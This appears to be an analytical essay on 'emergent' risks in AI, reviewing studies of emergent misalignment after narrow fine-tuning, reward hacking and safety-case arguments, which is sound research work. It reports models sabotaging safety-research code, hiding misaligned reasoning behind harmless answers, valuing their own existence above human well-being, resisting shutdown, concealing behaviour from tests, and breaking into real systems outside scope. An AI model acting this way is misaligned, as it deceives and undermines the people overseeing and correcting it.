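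Berti and colleagues give the rate of misaligned answers as about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for the later GPT-4.1. Models fine-tuned on matched control data did not show the effect. The effect also differs from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to comply with a harmful request, because here the user gets a harmful answer to a harmless request. When Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave their misaligned models a standard set of harmful requests in *An Emergent Mirage*, the replies hardly changed.

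Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that emergent misalignment doesn't require training on insecure code. They wrote correct and incorrect answers to questions about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on the correct answers had no such effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced misalignment, although a reward is only a number and contains far less information than a written example.

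The exact rates are less reliable. The original test had eight main questions, so a change from 0% to 80% on one of them would raise the average by ten points. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the AI judge and how they treated scores exactly at the cutoff. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music, and 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned.

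Domingues and colleagues used a much larger test of 3,202 questions and tasks covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. Across eight models, controls trained on the same prompts with good answers had rates of bad behaviour near zero. This doesn't contradict the result for unpopular tastes, because the controls were trained on ordinary answers rather than odd ones. Together the two studies suggest that the effect is real, but that the gap between a rate of 20% in one paper and 10% in another may come only from different scoring.

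### Which meanings of "emergent" apply?

Nobody trained GPT-4o to recommend violence, so its broad misbehaviour was untargeted. But the misbehaviour did have a training signal, since all 6,000 examples showed an assistant giving users code that could hurt them. "Emergent" here means that training on a narrow task had broad effects. The main experiment kept the model's size fixed, so it couldn't show whether misalignment rises sharply with scale.

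According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident, so they did not foresee it. Other researchers might have expected it. Asking them to rate a list of possible results before revealing the real one would give stronger evidence of what they expected than their calling the result surprising after seeing it.

Later work counts against calling the effect unforeseeable. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a given failure, such as flattering users. In their best method, an AI agent reads the dataset and rates how strongly and broadly the data would push the model towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines those ratings with how common the failure usually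 is and how prone the model was to it before fine-tuning.

Given one case where the failure increased and one where it didn't, this method ranks the first as riskier 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leading AI models that only read the question and a sample of the data scored between 48% and 65%. The test used new datasets and models stronger than any the method had learned from, which is the situation a developer faces.

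But Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, so somebody had to name each failure beforehand. Their forecaster also learned from fine-tuning experiments run after Betley and colleagues' discovery. Their results are good evidence that developers can now foresee many such cases, but they can't show that anyone could have foreseen the first.

Li and colleagues tried to predict which questions would get the most malicious answers after fine-tuning. They compared the original model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) for each test question with its average activations for the fine-tuning data. Questions whose activations were closer to that average got more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation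 was −0.07.

That figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because Li and colleagues averaged the results over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, and reported the result for the network layer with the best correlation. A forecast for one question would be less accurate. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards, so the basic result doesn't depend on one team's choices.

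### Villains in the training data

Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o to find out why fine-tuning on bad code would lead it to give advice about robbing banks. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into separate features, many of which people can interpret. From the 2.1 million features it produced, they picked out those that became more active after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened each one to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

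The most powerful feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other important features responded to sarcasm.

They suggest that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on harmful code strengthens its tendency to imitate villains, who are more likely to write such code. The model then picks up the villains' other habits as well. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text associated with those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If this account is right,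 the model learned the broad behaviour from its pretraining data, and fine-tuning on the narrow task elicited it.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that some other features weaken during fine-tuning, and that strengthening them again can restore good behaviour. So the change involves a weakening of the helpful assistant persona as well as a strengthening of the villainous one.

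Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation. They found that malice depended on how close a question was to the fine-tuning data in the fine-tuned models, but not in a model asked to play an evil character. Format also mattered, since rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. When they extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model got worse.

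These results are strong evidence against a single evil switch that works the same way in every model, but weaker evidence against villain features playing any part, because Wang and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by adjusting such features directly. They had already found that different datasets activated different mixtures of features and led to different kinds of misbehaviour.

The same research suggests ways for developers to detect misalignment early and suppress it. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the ordinary misalignment test still detected no misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Fewer than 200 examples of secure code were enough to suppress it in a model already trained on insecure code.

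### Sudden changes during training

Some researchers do report a steep curve, but over training steps rather than model size. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) trained a very small add-on to a model, called an adapter, and left the model's other parameters unchanged. Berti and colleagues write that the adapter's direction rotated suddenly over a narrow range of steps, and that Turner and colleagues linked this rotation to the model learning to be misaligned. Of six studies in Berti and colleagues' summary, three report an abrupt start and the other three didn't examine whether the start was abrupt.

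Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce the abrupt change in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, mainly using bad financial advice. The model became misaligned, but the one spike they saw in the adapter's direction, at about step 200, didn't coincide with a change in behaviour, and later rounds of training had no comparable spike. Forty good examples seemed to cure the model almost at once, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the cure was less lasting and the model could become misaligned again.

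The best-known case of a sudden change comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). The paper studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. The researchers told a model about three ways to cheat on programming exercises, such as ending a program early so that it seemed to pass its tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on exercises that Anthropic had used for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

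Berti and colleagues report that the model hardly cheated for about 50 steps, then quickly began to cheat often. Its behaviour got worse on all six misalignment tests at about the same time. When the researchers had it work on the code for their own safety research, it sabotaged the code 12% of the time. In 40% to 80% of misaligned responses, the model's reasoning was misaligned but its final answer looked harmless, so anyone reading only the answers would have missed the problem.

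Cheating may have risen steeply simply because reinforcement learning can reward a trick only after the model has tried it, and each reward makes the model more likely to try it again. The setup was also only partly "natural", because the exercises were real but the researchers had planted the knowledge of how to cheat. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it scored 0% on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

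Berti and colleagues think the Anthropic remedy with the best balance of benefits and drawbacks was a line in the training instructions saying that this kind of cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The broad bad behaviour therefore came less from the cheating itself than from what cheating implied about the kind of assistant the model was.

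A sudden change during training is a problem for a developer that tests only the finished model, but the developer can also save copies during training and test some of them, as Rao and colleagues did with every 25th copy. None of these curves shows that misalignment appears only above a certain model size. Turner and colleagues produced it in models with as few as half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, though they found more of it in larger models.

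### Do larger models develop values?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *Utility Engineering* that language models have value systems that become more coherent as the models grow. They asked 23 models which outcome they would prefer in pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of answering "A" wouldn't be mistaken for a preference.

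They then tested whether a single ranking could account for a model's choices. In their formula, each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If x's average is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The formula fitted larger models better, and they also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. For the largest, the probability of a cycle was below 1%.

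Part of this improvement may be a gain in capability. A model that answers at random will produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. A small model that can't follow the question will therefore look as if it has incoherent values. Mazeika and colleagues plotted cycles against scores on MMLU, an exam benchmark, and found that models with higher scores answered more consistently. Consistent answers are necessary for a coherent set of values, but a model could also give them by reliably imitating the kind of person who appears most often in its training data.

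Mazeika and colleagues argue that the values go beyond "parroting" biases in the training data. Coherence alone can't establish that, because a child brought up in a strict religion may have very coherent values that were all learned at home. To show that the values had another source, researchers would need to trace or remove the relevant training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology.

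The most alarming finding is that some models valued their own existence more than human well-being. The method relies mainly on stated preferences, and a model might act differently when given a real task and instructions. Gupta and colleagues describe a related case in which models seemed to sabotage their own shutdown. Later investigators attributed much of this behavior to ambiguous instructions and a strong incentive to finish the task. Gupta and colleagues don't deny that models could have goals, but they want researchers to rule out these other explanations first.

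*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) cites the work without these cautions, describing Mazeika and colleagues as "demonstrating that LLMs develop coherent preference systems". That description is fair if "preference system" means a consistent pattern of answers, but too strong if it means goals that a model pursues.

### From what a model can do to what it tends to do

Mazeika and colleagues begin by distinguishing capabilities from propensities, or dispositions. Domingues and colleagues make a similar distinction in that their definition of emergent misalignment excludes bad answers caused by a loss of capability. A model that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine because fine-tuning has damaged its knowledge needs a different remedy from one that gives the same advice with its knowledge intact.

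A disposition can also change while capabilities stay the same. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which adding 1% bad data to an ordinary fine-tuning set reduced honesty by over 20%. Scores on four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming didn't change, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the drop in honesty.

Some inferences between the two are sound, but many tempting ones aren't.

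| Observation | Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into a test network | It can break into that network under those conditions | Yes |
| A model can't break in, even with expert help and good tools | It is unlikely to break in alone, whatever its dispositions | Yes, for now |
| A model can write a convincing lie | It tends to lie to its users | No |
| A model says that it wants to rule the world | It has the skills to try | No |
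| A model refuses to help with an attack | It doesn't know how | No, because a different prompt or some fine-tuning may overcome the refusal |
| Larger models give more misaligned answers after the same fine-tuning | They had worse dispositions to begin with | No, because they may simply learn more from the same data |

Whether capability or disposition matters more depends on the danger. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital supplies the bad intention, so the model needs only the capability and a willingness to follow instructions. A model that attacked a hospital without being told to would need both the capability and a disposition to do so.

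The GPT-4 system card had already conflated the two in 2023 under the heading "risky emergent behaviors". Berti and colleagues' survey shows how the newer research can add to the confusion. At the start of their section on harmful behaviour, they say that "emergence" will now mean an ability that develops implicitly and will no longer involve model size. Two pages later, they call Betley and colleagues' effect "ability-gated in the sense of Wei et al.", which makes size relevant again. Their evidence is the effect's rate of 20% in GPT-4o and 50% in GPT-4.1. But two models that both show the effect can't reveal a threshold, and OpenAI hasn't said how they differ in size.

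The same survey also moves from capability to disposition. It describes experiments in which GPT-4, when prompted to reason step by step, could deceive other players in bluffing games more than 70% of the time, and then calls for ways to prevent "such deceptive tendencies". Success at bluffing when the game calls for it is evidence of skill rather than a tendency to deceive. The survey does mention some evidence about tendencies: priming the model with Machiavellian traits made it deceive more. But in that case the experimenters had supplied the trait.

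Rao and colleagues apply the opposite argument to emergent misalignment, which they introduce as a sudden "snap" in behaviour. They cite Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that smoother scoring can make jumps in ability disappear. That finding is a good reason to doubt claims that misalignment starts suddenly. But a model that gradually learned to recommend violence after training on insecure code would still be emergently misaligned in Betley and colleagues' sense, because their claim was about how far the behaviour spread.

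These mistakes are more about labels than facts. Berti and colleagues describe the individual experiments in enough detail for a careful reader to separate the meanings, and Rao and colleagues reproduce the effect that their title calls a mirage. Someone who reads only a summary is more likely to be misled. Turner and colleagues found emergent misalignment in models with only half a billion parameters, but a policymaker could take Betley and colleagues' result as evidence that models turn hostile above a certain size, and conclude that smaller ones are safe to fine-tune on almost anything.

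## Which safety measures depend on which kind of surprise

The case for precaution doesn't need the word "emergent". Without it, the argument goes like this:

1. Nobody can yet forecast every dangerous ability of the next model.
2. Developers can produce such abilities without aiming for them.
3. Tests miss some abilities of a finished model, and users can later add others.
4. Some of the resulting harms would be severe and hard to reverse.
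5. Some precautions cost little compared with the harm they could prevent.
6. So developers should take those precautions before they know whether a particular model is dangerous.

The conclusion of this argument is much weaker than that of the suspect argument, which was that neither forecasting nor control of training would protect us. Someone could accept every step of this one and still think good experiments would predict most dangers. Step 5 covers only "some" precautions, so each measure needs its own justification.

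### The premise behind each measure

The middle column gives roughly the least that somebody has to believe for each measure to make sense.

| Measure | Weakest premise that supports it | What would defeat the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The model may have a dangerous ability that nobody foresaw, and testing is cheap compared with the harm | Forecasts so good that tests add nothing, or tests so poor that their results change no decision |
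| Testing during training | An ability may rise sharply between one planned test and the next | Evidence that the ability rises slowly enough for tests before and after training to give adequate warning |
| Small steps in scale | A model slightly larger than the last one is less likely to hold a big surprise | Rises too steep for any affordable step, or gains that come from new training methods instead of scale |
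| A pause before training | Nobody can rule out in advance that the model will be dangerous | Reliable forecasts that it will be safe |
| Data filtering | Some of the training material teaches the ability, and the developer can remove it | An ability with no training signal, or with enough signal in material that the developer wants to keep |
| Monitoring and repeat testing after release | Tests miss some abilities, and people can add others later | Complete tests, and no further progress in prompts, tools or fine-tuning |

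Even if a capability rises smoothly, developers have reason to run some tests during training, because a model can do harm before release. A sharper rise calls for more frequent tests. Suppose a model's success rate at breaking into a network climbs from 1% to 60% while its training compute grows fourfold. A developer that tests after every fourfold increase in compute could get no results between those two rates, while one that tests after every 20% increase would get at least seven.

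Scaling up in small steps takes extra compute, and how much depends on how far ahead developers can forecast. Snell and colleagues' forecasting method worked up to about four times the compute. A developer planning a hundredfold increase could stay within that range with four steps of about 3.2 times each. Training the three intermediate models separately would use about 45% more compute than the final run alone, though the developer could sell access to them.

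Outside evaluators also rely on each model being close in capability to the last. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that the tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted a "roughly on-trend capability advancement". That reasoning would be much weaker after a large jump in capability.

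Small steps can also help when nothing is surprising. The Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its models could develop too quickly for the company to adopt adequate safety measures. That could happen even if Anthropic forecast every gain correctly.

Data filtering can prevent a dangerous ability only if something in training would have taught it. Filtering worked well for O'Brien and colleagues on dangerous biology knowledge, but much less well for Moonshot on hacking skills.

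Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows why it is worth checking transcripts more than once. It describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth dated from January and went unnoticed until August, when the company was collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, chosen more widely, and found nothing else as serious. These cases came from tests rather than public use, but someone also has to read the logs of public use to learn much from them.

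### When uncertainty is enough, and when it proves too much

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability that nobody foresaw. Releasing such a model without extra protection would cause $10 billion of damage on average. A round of tests costs $5 million and has a 50% chance of detecting the ability, in which case the developer can prevent the damage. The expected saving is

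p × d × H = 0.01 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $50 million

Here p is the chance that the ability exists, d is the chance that the tests detect it, and H is the harm. Tests also raise false alarms. If 5% of safe models trigger one, and each false alarm causes a delay costing $100 million, the expected cost rises by about $5 million. The tests are still worth five times what they cost, and remain worthwhile until p falls to about 0.2%.

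The developer doesn't need to know what the ability is, whether it rises sharply or where it came from. Nor does the developer need a precise value for p. If 0.1% and 1.9% seem equally likely, the average is 1%, and the answer is the same as if p were known to be 1%.

A pause is harder to justify. Suppose waiting a year before training costs $20 billion in delayed benefits. Even if the pause removed the danger completely, it would save only $100 million on average. If the potential harm were $10 trillion, the pause would save $100 billion on average and be well worth the cost.

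But a pause may only postpone the danger. If better tests developed during the year cut p from 1% to 0.9%, the expected saving would be $10 billion, half the cost. Blanchette and Vaast, in *Cyber attacks?*, want developers to slow capability gains and use the time to build "anticipatory thinking" into testing and governance. Whether the slowdown is worth it depends on how much safer the extra preparation would make the next model.

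"Nobody can rule it out" means only that the probability of harm is above zero. If the possible harm is large enough, any probability above zero will justify any precaution. For example, if someone values humanity's survival at 10¹⁸ dollars, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $1 trillion. The same reasoning would forbid many other new technologies. It would also forbid a pause in AI development, because nobody can rule out that pausing would let a less careful developer build the first catastrophic model. Choosing between pausing and continuing therefore requires comparing the probabilities of harm.

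Developers have used uncertainty to justify less drastic steps. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra when it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's highest hacking threshold, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. OpenAI had good reason to think the chance of this was well above zero, and a short delay was a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning the model would have been.

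A promise to stop whenever safety is in doubt could be very expensive to keep. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility lets a company respond to new evidence, but it also leaves the estimate of p to people who profit from continuing.

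### Anthropic's argument from earlier models

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes one about misalignment. It considers the danger that a model might use its access inside an organisation to cause serious harm, for example by sabotaging safety research. The report covers models that Anthropic had by 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2.

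For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of that harm that safeguards don't prevent

One of its arguments for thinking the first factor is small draws on earlier models. In outline:

1. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 and Model 2 in similar ways to its earlier models.
2. It has seen no severe, widespread misalignment in those earlier models.
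3. It would probably have seen such misalignment, because models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities".
4. So Mythos 5 and Model 2 are unlikely to have it either.

A model would need covert capabilities to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's evidence is that the models are bad at reasoning without leaving traces, at disguising their actions and at misbehaving selectively. He thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that this evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise.

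Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". If Model 2 had suddenly acquired a tendency, absent from all earlier models, to sabotage research, Anthropic could learn little about it from the good behaviour of those models.

A sudden rise in covert capabilities would instead make Anthropic's checks on the new model less informative. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that the checks would catch 90% of such models. If the checks find nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5%. If misaligned models were better at hiding and the checks would catch only 20% of them, finding nothing would lower the chance only to about 4%. A gain in capability can therefore weaken the evidence about a model's disposition even if the disposition hasn't changed.

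If Anthropic foresaw a sharp change, it could allow for it by giving less weight to its older models. A sharp change that nobody foresaw is a bigger problem for the argument. Gradual change is easier to handle because each model resembles the last one tested, but small changes can still add up over several generations.

Mowshowitz shares Anthropic's concern about sudden change and adds that a model may gain a capability long before using it. A model that understands the consequences of getting caught might not attempt sabotage until it expects to succeed. Its behaviour could then change abruptly even though its skill had grown smoothly. This is a conjecture about how capable models would reason, but if it is right, a smooth capability curve is weak evidence that behaviour will also change smoothly.

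Model 2 seems to be a fairly small step, which helps Anthropic's argument. The company says the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and on its general index Model 2 is only about a month of progress ahead of Mythos 5. But the step looks larger on the kind of work Anthropic would use the model for. On CoBench, which tests whether models can diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

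Some older tests can't measure a sudden jump in capability. Axios quotes Anthropic's admission that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If models already get nearly full marks on a test, their scores can barely rise, however suddenly the models improve.

In an earlier pilot report, Anthropic (2025) dealt with continuity more explicitly by setting conditions that a later model had to meet for the analysis of Claude Opus 4 to apply to it. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 didn't. Conditions like these make an argument from past models easier to check, because readers know in advance when it stops applying.

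The claim that Anthropic would have noticed misalignment also depends on the company checking its test transcripts. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, Anthropic began reviewing them on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four break-ins. These models didn't need covert capabilities to escape notice, because the company hadn't yet looked at the transcripts.

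Anthropic also hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts from another incident when it published the August report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) later described how Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs in AISI's tests, affecting real people and organisations.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic corrected its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" after finding that it had run contractors' chats without its bioweapon filters. Anthropic said that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely. This large gap in the record weakens arguments based on Anthropic's past experience.

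Anthropic rated the current risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because of the recent security incidents. Mowshowitz leans towards "medium".

### What METR accepted and disputed

METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. It agreed that the risk was low but questioned Anthropic's methodology, according to Mowshowitz's summary in "Anthropic Versus Anthropic". Both can be true, because a weak argument can still have a correct conclusion.

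Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review. Such a review can check whether an argument is coherent, but independently establishing whether Model 2 has changed suddenly would require access to the model or to data about it.

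METR had much more access when it reviewed a different section, on the risk that AI will automate research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation. This disagreement was about whether a change had already happened, so a better forecast of the next model wouldn't settle it.

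Anthropic had struggled to measure this in February too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that models had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Staff can notice useful changes that a benchmark misses, but the impressions of 16 people are a weak basis for detecting a sudden change.

### Is it pedantic to separate the meanings?

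Someone could object that real cases combine the different kinds of surprise. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill rose steeply on some tests, arrived ahead of the trend and apparently wasn't a goal of its training. These distinctions don't matter to a hospital that needs to install a security update.

The objection is right about the hospital, but a developer has to decide which safety measures to fund. A better forecast of Mythos Preview's skills could have given software maintainers more time, but wouldn't have made the model worse at hacking. Filtering might have weakened the model somewhat, as it did Moonshot's. More frequent tests during training could have warned Anthropic earlier, but would have helped the maintainers only if Anthropic had told them.

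One case in which several kinds of surprise occurred together also doesn't show how often they will. Suppose that 30% of dangerous abilities rise sharply and 30% are unforeseen. If the two are independent, 9% of dangerous abilities are both. If they always occur together, the figure is 30%. Sharp, unforeseen abilities leave the least time to respond, so developers need to know which figure is closer to the truth. Recording every case only as "emergent" would prevent them from finding out.
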